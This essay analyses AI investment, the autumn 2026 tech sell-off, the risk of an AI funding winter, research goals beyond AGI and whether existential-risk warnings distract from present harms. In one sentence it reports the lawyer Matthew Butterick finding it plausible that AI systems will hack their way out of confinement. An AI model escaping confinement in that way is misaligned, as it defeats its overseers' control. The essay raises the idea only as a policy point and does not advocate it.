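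The spending of 2026 needs much less than that, and ordinary products have earned as much. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, replied to such doubts by pointing out that Google and Meta together make about $400 billion a year from advertising. A product that is modestly useful to billions of people can be extremely valuable. But the essay underestimates the revenue needed. It says that $400 billion of data centres must earn $400 billion over their lifetimes to avoid being a bubble in the short term, which leaves nothing for running costs or a return. With those included, they would need to earn nearly $900 billion.

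A reader replied to Cahn that even the larger plans would not need general AI. The reader put world wages at about $55 trillion a year and world output at $110 trillion, so a 1% saving on wages and a 3% rise in output would be worth nearly $4 trillion a year. But customers keep much of the benefit from a new technology, especially when several companies sell similar versions of it. If AI companies captured a quarter of the gain, they would earn about $1 trillion a year, which is not enough for the 100-gigawatt plan. Cahn's claim therefore looks wrong for the money companies have already spent, but plausible for the most ambitious proposals unless AI short of general intelligence changes office work far more than the reader assumed.

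One of Cahn's reasons also proved wrong. He thought progress in new models had tapered off, yet Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose roughly ninefold between his essay and May 2026, largely because its models had become better at programming. By July he was writing that AI coding offered a clearer way to make money from data centres. His forecast in *AI in 2026* (Cahn, 2025) that many data centres would fall behind schedule held up better. In October, Microsoft lowered its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late.

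### Marcus's case that the profits will not come

Gary Marcus, who warned in 2018 that driverless cars could bring on a winter, doubts the AI business more than the technology's prospects. In August 2023 he asked whether generative AI, which produces text, images and code, would turn out to be a dud. Marcus (2026) argues in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that events now support his doubts. Competing companies use similar techniques and data, so none can keep a lead for long, and they have to cut prices. Training costs keep rising, and one family of Anthropic models reportedly cost $10 billion to develop. He writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller cloud companies Nscale and CoreWeave have never been demonstrably profitable, except for one quarter in which Anthropic benefited from what he calls heavy subsidies from Elon Musk.

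Competition can make a company lose money even on a popular model that works as promised. Suppose a company spends $10 billion developing a model that brings in $5 billion a month, of which 40% is left after running costs. It would take five months to recover the $10 billion. If a rival releases something better after three months and customers leave, the company loses $4 billion.

Growing revenue is the best reply to Marcus, but revenue can grow without profit. Google's cloud business made an operating profit of $11.1 billion in the third quarter, so selling computing power is clearly profitable on ordinary accounting. However, some of its customers are AI developers spending investors' money, and they might buy less if investors stopped funding them. The evidence on developers' profits is thin. A Letter a Day reported that Anthropic was on track for $10.9 billion of revenue and its first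 operating profit in the second quarter, which is presumably the quarter that Marcus discounts. One profitable quarter would be encouraging, but it would not show that the company can make money when prices fall and each new model costs more than the last.

Marcus concedes that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. Anyone who acted on his warning in 2023 would have missed three years in which AI companies raised record sums and built the systems that now bring in most of their revenue. Cahn has also raised the figure in his question, from $200 billion in September 2023 to $1.5 trillion in July 2026, without a collapse in between. A forecast of a bust with no date can never be proved wrong, and neither can an undated forecast of general AI. The bust may still come, but the forecast does little to help a funder decide when to leave.

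### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in autumn 2026. Peck (2026) had reported in late September that investors were already beginning to ask for profits (*The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*). On 29 October Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% in the worst trading day in its history, erasing about $500 billion of market value (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Amazon's shares dropped by about 7% later that day. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, lost 5.5%, leaving it about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*).

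Investors gave many reasons for the falls. Alphabet missed forecasts for revenue and profit, and its search business grew by 12% rather than the 15% analysts expected. Its fall was one of the largest, partly because some investors feared that AI had become good enough to draw people away from web search. At Amazon, investors disliked weak growth outside the cloud business and a free cash flow that had fallen from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. Microsoft's shares rose by about 4% because Azure grew quickly and the company spent less than expected.

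Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026) that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was also looking for a new chief executive to replace Jensen Huang. Marcus thought the change mattered because Huang had invested heavily in Nvidia's own customers and a successor might stop. The Bank of England added that conflict in the Middle East had raised energy prices and interest rates. Some hedge funds made the falls in tech stocks worse by selling shares to reduce their borrowing.

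None of these accounts gives a missed date for general AI as the cause. The targets companies missed were for quarterly sales and profit. Fitzgerald counts how often executives mention superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) when they present their results. The October count was zero at both Amazon and Alphabet, though both companies told investors to expect higher spending in 2027.

Hopes for general AI could still have affected share prices without anyone mentioning them. Suppose an AI company would be worth $1 trillion if it only ever sold products like today's and $5 trillion if it were the first to build general AI. Investors who put the chance of that at 20% would value the company at $1.8 trillion. If they lowered their estimate to 5%, its value would fall by a third, to $1.2 trillion, with no change in its current sales.

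In 2025 Cahn used a similar idea to argue that markets implied a higher chance of general AI than scientists' own reasoning did. Since then the two have moved in opposite directions. In *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, published at the end of November, Cahn (2026) says that AI itself had never been stronger while the market was "nosediving", and lists recent progress in chip design, hardware engineering and battery research. As an early-stage investor, he profits if others come to share his enthusiasm, and some of his examples are demonstrations or companies his firm backs. But independent measures also showed abilities rising quickly through the autumn, so a fall in the expected chance of general AI would be a strange explanation for the sell-off.

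Cahn instead blames unsustainable capital spending and companies paying one another. On this account, AI was improving while the finances deteriorated. The winter argument doesn't cover this case, because it depends on funders losing faith in the technology before they withdraw.

### From falling shares to a research winter

A fall in share prices does not directly reduce a laboratory's funding. It leads companies to cut capital spending only if they can no longer raise the money they need or decide that building is no longer worthwhile. Those cuts lead to an AI winter only if research funding then collapses too.

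Share prices matter most to companies that have to sell new shares. *In AI, it's a tale of two diverging investor classes* (Hof, 2026) reports that in October Meta was planning to sell shares to pay for further expansion. A company whose shares trade at $100 can raise $50 billion by issuing 500 million of them. At $70 it has to issue about 714 million, so its existing owners give up a larger part of the business to fund the same data centres. Lenders may also ask for more interest once shareholders become less willing to absorb losses.

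There were signs of this by early December. Radar Digital's *BoE warns about AI debt and proposes reducing capital requirements* (2026) reported that some private credit funds had grown more selective about AI borrowers with weaker finances, especially for data centres. Banks were struggling to sell a $3.1 billion loan for AI chips that had Nvidia's backing, according to a Bloomberg story relayed by AIAIAI.FYI. In August, Epoch AI had argued that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI computing, since investors had lent nearly $50 billion for Anthropic's expansion, much of it before the company's revenue took off. Those loans are good evidence of how willing investors were to lend in early 2026, but weaker evidence of what they will do after the chip industry has lost a quarter of its market value.

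Capital spending itself had not fallen. The four companies' combined plans for 2026 hardly changed between July and October, and all the early guidance for 2027 was for higher spending. But executives gave that guidance before most of the November losses. Companies that have signed contracts years ahead also can't cut spending quickly, so it could remain high for a while after they lose confidence in it.

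Oracle shows how a company might cut its capital spending without a panic. In October it told investors that it expected its free cash flow to turn positive in the second half of its 2028 financial year and its capital spending to fall in 2029. Its shares rose by as much as 13% that day. A planned reduction can please investors, and a fall in spending after a building boom may only mean that construction is finished.

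Even a severe cut would leave a lot of funding and computing power. If the four companies halved their capital spending in 2027, they would spend about $350 billion, slightly less than in the boom year of 2025. The computers they already own would also keep working. A company that buys 20 units of computing power each year, each lasting five years, has 100 units. If it halves its purchases, it will have 90 after one year and 50 after five. Researchers would notice slower growth almost at once, because they had been expecting more machines, but they would have much less than they have now only after a long cut.

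A missed target could start or deepen such a cut if borrowers had relied on it. A shareholder hoping for general AI can wait another ten years if the first date passes, but a developer with a five-year lease has to pay every month. If it signed the lease expecting an automated researcher in 2028 to multiply its revenue, and the researcher doesn't work until 2031, the delay could bankrupt it. Debt therefore makes delays more dangerous, because lenders may be unable to absorb the losses even if a method is only late and not impossible.

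Late profits can do the same damage whether or not general AI is involved. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, listed late profits among his concerns in November, along with overvalued returns and weakening public trust, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). If customers take seven years to reorganise around AI instead of three, the assets bought in 2026 will mostly be worn out or obsolete before the revenue arrives.

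A sharp fall in AI investment within the next few years seems quite possible. The most likely causes are slow revenue growth, expensive borrowing and overbuilding. Missing a target date for general AI would probably add to these, mainly by lowering revenue forecasts, and its effect would be hard to separate from theirs afterwards. An AI winter is less likely than a fall in investment, because it would also require customers to lose interest in products they now use every day, or governments and profitable companies to stop paying for research.

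### Who would be hit

AI start-ups would suffer first. Cahn compares them with the software companies that survived a slump in 2022 by laying off staff. A software company that has $100 million in revenue and spends $20 million on serving customers and $110 million on staff can break even by cutting staff spending to $80 million. But most AI start-ups have few staff and spend nearly all their money on computing power, so they can't save much without serving fewer customers or abandoning the next model. Cahn expects many to raise money at much lower valuations or go bankrupt. He also thinks venture funds may have little left to rescue them, since many spent their entire budgets in 2026.

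The largest laboratories differ in their financial positions. Google DeepMind's parent company made $26 billion of profit in a bad quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic have large revenues, but also large commitments to pay for computing power. Anthropic has the money from its share sale, while Hof reported that OpenAI was still arranging a $30 billion funding round in October to last until its own sale. A winter could therefore leave AI research more concentrated in a few rich companies, much as the slump in driverless cars left that field more concentrated in Waymo.

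Lenders' losses could reach people who have never invested in AI directly, since insurers and private credit funds manage other people's savings. The Bank of England found that the autumn's falls had so far spread little to other markets. Its staff had warned a year earlier, in *All chips in!* (2025), that some measures of American share prices were close to their levels at the peak of the dot-com bubble.

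A collapse in construction would hurt the wider economy more. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that AI construction in the United States will average about 3.6% of national output a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than canals, railways or electrification took in their booms. Halving it would cut spending by up to 1.8% of output, though foreign chip factories would bear part of that loss.

Universities depend less on these investors. Much of their research money comes from governments, which could cut it if a recession reduced tax receipts, just as Congress cut fusion research while it was trying to reduce the deficit. But a crash might also bring some researchers back to universities. Cahn complained in 2025 that AI companies were offering doctoral students so much money that staying at university had become almost impossible to justify. He thought this bad for long-term research, because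 companies reward work that produces results within one to three years and favour a single approach. Computing power would probably be cheaper after a crash too, but AI chips are old after five or six years, so the benefit would be shorter than after the dot-com crash, when bankrupt telephone companies left behind optical fibre that worked for decades.

AI safety groups, which work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, could also lose funding if technology shares fall, because several of their main donors made their money in technology. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is the main source of money for Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Jaan Tallinn, another large donor, led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021. A donor with $10 billion, half of it in AI shares, who gives away 5% each year would give $500 million. If those shares lost 60% of their value,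 the donor's wealth would fall to $7 billion and annual giving to $350 million, a 30% loss of income for the safety groups even if they had missed no target.

AI safety researchers have already lost grants because of a fraud that had nothing to do with their work. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, its charitable Future Fund, which had awarded the grants, collapsed too.

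A crash might also give safety researchers more time. As a hypothetical example, if AI progress slowed by half while safety work shrank by 30%, there would be 40% more safety work for each step forward in AI, assuming the same kind of work continued. But companies short of money might dismiss their safety teams before their sales staff, or release models sooner to bring in revenue. The systems they had already built would still be in use and would still need to be checked for problems.

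## Should research money go to present-day problems instead of general AI?

Researchers can't prevent a fall in AI investment, but they might make their field less vulnerable to one by changing what they work on. The usual recommendation is to move money from general AI to present-day problems, such as reading medical scans or checking whether hiring software discriminates. Some people favour this for reasons unrelated to a funding winter.

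Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that general AI is a poor guide to what researchers should study. They describe six traps that stop a field from choosing good goals, and think talk of general AI makes each one worse. They do not claim that general AI is impossible or that failing to reach it will drive funders away, so their argument does not depend on a funding winter.

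### Six traps

People fall into the "illusion of consensus" when they share a term and assume they share a goal. One laboratory may use "general AI" to mean a system that can pass professional exams, while another means one that can run a household. Both can report progress towards general AI, and a funder may not notice that they are building different things. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not object to disagreement itself. Researchers who study fairness in AI, for example, now widely accept that people hold incompatible ideas of fairness, so they can argue openly about which one a system should satisfy.

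Vague research goals have the effect of "supercharging bad science". If nobody has said what would count as failure, researchers can present almost any result as a success. In one paper, researchers treated a model's ability to link objects with their wider visual setting as evidence of "imagination", a human faculty that may have little to do with what the model was doing. Researchers also tend to explore their data first and then write as though they had been testing a prediction from the start. This is easier when the prediction concerns something as loosely defined as general intelligence.

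"Presuming value-neutrality" means treating a choice about values as a purely technical one. For instance, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined universal intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Anyone who turns this definition into a usable test has to decide which goals and environments matter, even though the mathematics looks neutral. If the test awards points for mathematics but none for comforting a frightened child, its designers have made a judgment about what is worth building.

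In a "goal lottery", researchers adopt a goal because of luck or money, even though it has too little merit. Companies once invested in expert systems while most of the field neglected neural networks, for reasons that turned out to be mistaken. Researchers now compete for top scores on popular tests because high scores bring money and reputation, even when the scores are poor predictors of how a system will perform in use.

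Developers who say their model can do anything can put off deciding what it is for. This creates "generality debt", which resembles the debt programmers build up when they postpone repairs. Engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, which a product meant for every environment doesn't have.

"Normalized exclusion" means leaving out people who will use or be affected by AI, along with experts from other fields. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point to image-recognition systems that mistook Black people for gorillas. Journalists reported the problem in 2015, and companies had still not solved it more than eight years later. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also cite reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count general AI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits, a test that few patients or teachers would have chosen.

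The paper makes three recommendations. Researchers should state their goals very specifically, so that others can judge whether the goals are worthwhile and whether anyone has reached them. The field should pursue many goals by many methods, and could spread its computing power more evenly among them. More people should help choose the goals, including users, the workers who label training data and experts from other disciplines. If the field still wants a single overarching aim, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That aim is hard to oppose, but it is vaguer than most definitions of general AI and doesn't meet their own standard of specificity.

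### Would specific goals make funding safer?

A funder can check whether a program reads scans as accurately as a radiologist, and stop paying if it doesn't. One such failure is weak evidence about the rest of the field. If a funder spends $100 million on a single project with a 30% chance of success, there is a 70% chance of ending up with nothing. If the funder divides the money among ten smaller projects, each with an independent 30% chance, the chance that all ten fail is less than 3%. Each success would be worth less, but even a few would give the funder a reason to continue.

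This protection depends on the projects failing independently. If all ten use the same method and it has a serious flaw, they can fail together even if their purposes differ. Buyers wanted expert systems for tasks as different as configuring computers and diagnosing infections, but they shared the problem of maintaining them. Variety in methods therefore probably protects a field more than modest goals do.

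### Who favours practical aims?

Some leading researchers also want to drop general AI as the field's goal. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, propose a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important they do, and can also fill gaps where people have no ability. They would measure progress by how quickly the system learns new tasks. They argue that people are not general either, since even Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever, plays badly by computer standards.

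Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk objected that the brain is general in theory, because with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that nobody has unlimited time or memory, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The disagreement has limited bearing on funding, because a machine that could quickly learn to beat people at anything important would meet most definitions of general AI, and its builders could miss their target dates just as badly.

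*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) likewise keeps general AI as a reference point but recommends approaching it through specialised systems that work together. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Selina Xu argued in the New York Times in August 2025 that Silicon Valley was too preoccupied with general AI and that China was doing more to put existing AI to use.

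Van der Weij reported that 77% of respondents to AAAI's 2025 survey prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing general AI directly. Someone with that priority could still want general AI, as long as it is built carefully, so the result doesn't quite show support for focusing on present-day problems instead.

#### American and Chinese policy

The American government's language has become more ambitious. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). After that deadline, people were still unsure what the term meant and some agencies still said "AI", according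 to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

The US government's science spending is more practical than the language it uses about AI. In July the adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that more than 15 federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to AI-driven scientific research, according to *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026). The programme, called the Genesis Mission, covers fields such as energy, agriculture and health. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had also described slow adoption by large organisations as a bottleneck.

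China's stated policy puts more weight on using AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI-equipped devices and software agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' different priorities to government policy and to constraints on their industry, which presumably include limited access to advanced chips. But DeepSeek and Alibaba have both named general AI, or something beyond it, as an aim.

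An adoption rate is easier to check than the arrival of general AI, but officials can stretch the definition of either. If every phone with an AI assistant counts as adoption, China could meet its target before most businesses have changed how they work.

### Practical work did not prevent the last winter

Expert systems were a turn from general intelligence to narrow, useful programs, but the boom in them still collapsed. American public research also became more applied, rising from 58% of federal AI spending in 1984 to 69% in 1988, according to the National Research Council. Excluding the Strategic Computing Initiative, which DARPA budgeted as applied work, the applied share still rose from 22% to 46%. This shift did not prevent the cuts of the 1990s, though a more theoretical field might have fared worse.

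At the 1984 panel on AI winter, transcribed by McDermott and colleagues, Roger Schank worried about what the change would do to science. He said that it was fine to build "derivative things" but not to build only those, and he feared that new students would think a doctorate meant building another expert system. Company jobs were easier and more attractive than starting a university laboratory, and DARPA could offer research grants but not raise salaries. Schank had also heard that the conference had accepted only completed work that year, which would have excluded new, half-formed ideas.

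Schank's worry is reasonable because products draw on earlier research, and if everyone is building products, nobody is producing the ideas for the next ones. He told the panel that expectations were too low because researchers had forgotten that they were there to do science and were "nowhere near the solution".

Ron Ohlander of DARPA replied that the field had room for both scientists and engineers. The industry had grown so fast that it had no engineers, so scientists were doing the engineering until companies could train some. B. Chandrasekaran wanted researchers to list what they already knew how to do and let other people do it. He described useful applications as "10% AI and 90% other", and thought that AI might be better off if they became a separate business, so that researchers could concentrate on unsolved problems. He added that people in AI could build things and do research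 at the same time, unlike those in some other theoretical sciences.

Chandrasekaran's plan works only if somebody still funds basic research on the unsolved problems after the applications have left. A race towards an ambitious goal can draw scientists away from that research, much as a product boom can. Many of the AI companies that David Cahn blamed for luring doctoral students away from universities were pursuing general AI.

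### The long wait for speech recognition

Bell Laboratories was trying to recognise single spoken digits in the 1950s, but general-purpose dictation software for continuous speech did not go on sale until 1997. The National Research Council's account focuses largely on James and Janet Baker, who began working on the problem as graduate students in 1970. Most researchers were trying to give programs information about grammar, the speaker and what the speaker might want to say. The Bakers instead used the probability that particular words would follow one another, and their method soon outperformed competing systems.

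When the Bakers worked at IBM in the late 1970s, their speech recognition program was still far from a product. It had a vocabulary of 1,000 words and needed about an hour to decode one sentence. They left in 1979 for a subsidiary of Exxon, which gave up on speech recognition less than three years later. They then founded Dragon Systems, which survived on custom projects, government contracts and simpler products that required users to pause between words. Dragon got its first DARPA contract for continuous speech in 1986, eleven years before it finished the program.

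An investor who put a dollar into speech research in 1971, when DARPA's programme began, would have needed about $12 back in 1997 to earn 10% a year. Few private funders would wait that long, especially when rivals could use the same methods. IBM released a competing program soon after Dragon's.

A funder who insisted on quick results would probably have stopped this work. Its history supports patient funding, but it gives no particular reason to aim for general AI, because transcribing speech is a specific goal with a test that anyone can understand. Specific goals can take a long time to reach, and although Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask researchers to say exactly what they are trying to do, none of their three recommendations requires researchers to finish soon.

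Work on difficult goals can also produce useful things that nobody planned. For example, programmers needed automatic memory management to make John McCarthy's language Lisp run well. The National Research Council traces Lisp's influence to Java and many other languages used outside AI. This is a reason to work on hard problems, but McCarthy could have designed Lisp without anyone promising a machine with general intelligence.

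### When a general model does the specific job

The best way to get a good tool for one job may now be to build a general-purpose model and adapt it, an objection nobody could have made convincingly in 1984. A general-purpose model need not be general AI, but companies have built the most capable ones partly in the hope of reaching general AI.

In an early comparison from 2023, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested GPT-4, a general-purpose model, against Med-PaLM 2, a language model that Google had trained further on medical material. They gave GPT-4 no extra medical training, but they showed it similar questions with worked answers, had it reason in steps, and combined its answers from several attempts in which the choices were reordered. GPT-4 got 90.2% right on questions in the style of American medical licensing exams, compared with 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2, so it made about a quarter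 fewer errors.

That result has limits. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, which made GPT-4, and Med-PaLM 2 had started as a general language model. Exam questions are also much tidier than real patients' cases. Purpose-built systems have done extremely well in some other fields. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold specifically to predict the shapes of proteins, and two of its makers shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2024.

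Goldfeder and colleagues think specialised systems should outperform general ones in the long run. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method is better than every other on all possible problems. They also argue that a system with limited resources will do better if it concentrates them on fewer tasks. But the theorem covers vast numbers of problems with no pattern that anyone would want to learn. Real jobs also overlap, so training on more tasks can sometimes improve performance on each. For example, a model that has learned to read English for legal work does not have to learn it again for medical work.

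When a general model and a purpose-built system can both do a job, cost could often decide between them. Suppose the general model costs $10 billion to develop and each purpose-built system costs $5 million. Developing the general model is cheaper if it covers more than 2,000 different jobs. But suppose each query costs 2 cents on the general model and a tenth of a cent on a purpose-built system. A company with a billion queries a year would pay $20 million to use the general model and $1 million to use its own system, so it would recover the cost of developing that system within months.

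A funder who cared only about present-day problems might sensibly use a general model for most of them. In a hospital, for example, somebody would still have to collect the data, decide which errors are most dangerous and check the results on patients. This work needs money whether or not the model is general.

### The goal and the way people sell it

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the reply that better definitions would let the field keep general AI as its goal. They accept that the levels Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023 clear up some of the confusion, and that they cannot rule out a version that avoids every trap. But they think people often choose general AI because they want one unifying vision, which conflicts with pursuing many goals. They also think the words "intelligence" and "general" raise such high expectations that people will exaggerate however carefully researchers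 define them.

Some of the problems come from the goal of general AI and others from how people advertise it. A laboratory that pursued the goal in private, wrote down a precise definition and promised nobody a date would avoid the second kind. The table gives a judgement of which problems would remain.

| Problem | Would the quiet laboratory still have it? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | Mostly not | An agreed definition and test |
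| Bad science | Partly, since a clear goal does not ensure good experiments | Stating predictions in advance |
| Hidden value judgements | Yes, unless it also explained why it chose that definition | Open argument about what to count |
| Goal lottery | Yes, if money or fashion chose the goal | Support for several goals and methods |
| Generality debt | Yes | Choosing and testing each use |
| Exclusion | Yes | A say for users and other experts |
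| Funders who feel deceived about dates | No | More cautious promises |

The winter argument depends on the last problem, which isn't one of the six traps and comes almost entirely from advertising. Most of the traps that come from the goal itself concern whether research is good or fair, and they could persist for decades without anyone losing a grant. The main exception is the goal lottery, because a field that has put nearly everything into one approach has little left if that approach fails. Someone worried only about a winter therefore has more reason to change what researchers promise and how many methods they try than to give up on general AI.

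### Promising less

In *NLP Meets the World*, Wilson (2025) advises language technology researchers on how to talk to journalists. Wilson draws on the computer scientist James Hendler, who gave three causes for the winter of the 1980s: government cuts in the 1970s took effect after a delay, much cheaper AI hardware disrupted the field, and researchers "disowned" expert systems that were succeeding in industry. The first cause fits the American figures poorly, because federal AI spending grew every year from 1984 to 1988. The third is more useful, because if people stop calling a technology AI once it works, the field will always seem to consist of unfulfilled promises.

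Wilson recommends that researchers talk about successes that people have forgotten, such as spam filters, early search engines and software that made old printed texts searchable. They can also point to the decades between the 1960s chatbot ELIZA and modern voice assistants to show that products take time. Wilson advises them to explain what they mean by words like "understand" and "reason", and to use plainer words where possible. Wilson thinks realistic expectations do the field little harm compared with a sudden collapse, but admits that one careful researcher is unlikely to change the public's view.

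This is good advice for a professor, but it may not reach the executives raising billions of dollars, who matter more. Schank considered the press irrelevant compared with big business. Executives also influence investors far more than professors do, and they still gain by promising more than their rivals. Funders could reduce that advantage by keeping a record of each applicant's forecasts. If a group had promised results in three years and taken nine, funders could assume that its next three-year project would also take nine.

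### Stages, funders and neglected work

Funders can also limit their losses by paying in stages. Suppose a five-year programme costs $20 million a year, and reviewers can usually tell within two years if a method cannot work. A funder who checks progress each year would typically lose $40 million on such a method instead of $100 million. The smaller, earlier loss would also cause less embarrassment.

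DARPA's later speech research is a good example. From the mid-1980s, the agency and the National Bureau of Standards held annual tests, which also attracted AT&T, Cambridge University and a French laboratory. Participants quickly adopted whatever had worked best, and the techniques soon reached products. However, the National Research Council notes that the tests may have narrowed the range of methods people tried. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticise this kind of chase for top scores. The speech tests probably did more good than most because transcribing a test sentence is close to what a customer wants, whereas no one has an equally direct test for general AI.

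A wider range of funders helps most when they are unlikely to withdraw at the same time. IBM turned against broad support for AI in about 1960, and ARPA began funding it on a large scale soon afterwards. When DARPA stopped its speech programme in the 1970s, IBM was still working on the problem. Exxon gave up in the early 1980s, and DARPA returned in 1984. This unplanned sequence kept speech research going for decades. Today's funders may be so closely tied that they would all withdraw at once.

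Governments have little power to redirect the pursuit of general AI through research grants, because companies now pay for most of it. The $5 billion that American agencies have committed to AI in science is less than three days of capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. That sum would make almost no difference if added to those companies' budgets, but it would give a neglected subject that now receives $1 billion six times as much funding.

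Companies have little reason to pay for methods that rivals can copy freely, or for independent tests that might embarrass their products. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that developers often sell software that predicts crime or judges job applicants without good evidence that it works. Public money could pay to test whether such software works. That money would do less good if it were taken from other research, and Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that total federal science funding was set to fall in 2027.

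Public funders could also support alternatives to the most popular approach. The National Research Council thought nobody could have predicted the success of statistical methods in speech recognition, and concluded that it was important to support competing approaches, even unfashionable ones. In 2026 that would mean paying for methods other than large language models. Much of that money may look wasted if language models lead to general AI, but if they stall, researchers with a working alternative will have something to show funders who are thinking of leaving.

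## Should law and public attention put present harms before distant risks?

Critics of warnings about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe, say these warnings draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. A rich funder can pay for research on both, but a legislature can't easily add hours to its week, so a committee that spends an afternoon on machines that might escape human control can't spend it on fraud, biased hiring software or job losses. The critics could be right even if AI never has another funding winter, so their claim needs its own evidence.

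### The case against talking about doomsday

Matthew Butterick is a lawyer who represents plaintiffs in eight copyright cases over AI. In September 2026, after Anthropic employees had warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, he wrote in *Big AI to humanity* that science-fiction scenarios are "primarily a vessel for fear" and do not point to realistic changes in policy (Butterick, 2026). He does expect AI to cause some kind of catastrophe, and finds it plausible that AI systems will hack their way out of confinement. But he objects that a story about a rogue machine designing a supervirus gives legislators little they can act on.

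*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that warnings of superhuman AI divert attention and money to safeguards that nobody can design until such AI exists. It also argues that the public comes to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse. The paper calls on governments to concentrate on job displacement, bias and the concentration of computing power in a few companies.

Similar arguments circulated widely in 2023. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender wrote in Scientific American that talk of the end of humanity drew attention away from demonstrated harms and suited technology companies. *Big bang, low bar* replies to a Nature editorial from that June, which said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee later took a milder view.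 The committee thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers, but it would not rule out catastrophe.

These critics are right only if warnings about distant risks take attention that would otherwise have gone to present harms. The warnings might instead draw attention from sport or tax policy, or make people more interested in AI in general. A voter who first hears about AI through a story about extinction may later read about voice-cloning fraud.

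### What warnings do to public concern

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the effect on the public in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

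They assigned participants to four groups. One read five headlines and opening passages about existential risks, another read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

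The warnings made people take existential risk more seriously, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, when they should have fallen if the warnings had distracted people from those harms. The 0.12-point increase was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the many hypotheses they were testing.

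One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential warnings rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after the adjustment. The third experiment, with more participants who each rated more statements, found a rise of 0.11 points instead. That rise could easily be chance, but its reported p-value implies a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with at most a small drop.

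These experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make people stop caring about bias or fraud. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of exposure. The control group read nothing about AI, so if reading about AI raises concern about all its risks, that increase could have hidden some distraction from present harms. Participants could also give ten out of ten to both extinction and fraud, whereas a committee chair with limited time has to choose between them.

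A September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, makes much the same distinction. According to the review, the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

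### What legislators worked on

Governments have spent some time on existential risk. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points to the international summit that Britain's prime minister convened in 2023 and to California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill aimed largely at such risks. The state's legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

Most AI laws in American states deal with existing harms. States enacted 144 AI laws in 2025, of which 67 restricted deepfakes, according to MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts another 109 by 1 July 2026. Fourteen covered companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, and at least six restricted health insurers' use of AI. In 2025, California and New York passed safety laws for the most advanced models, but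 by July 2026 only Illinois was close to following them.

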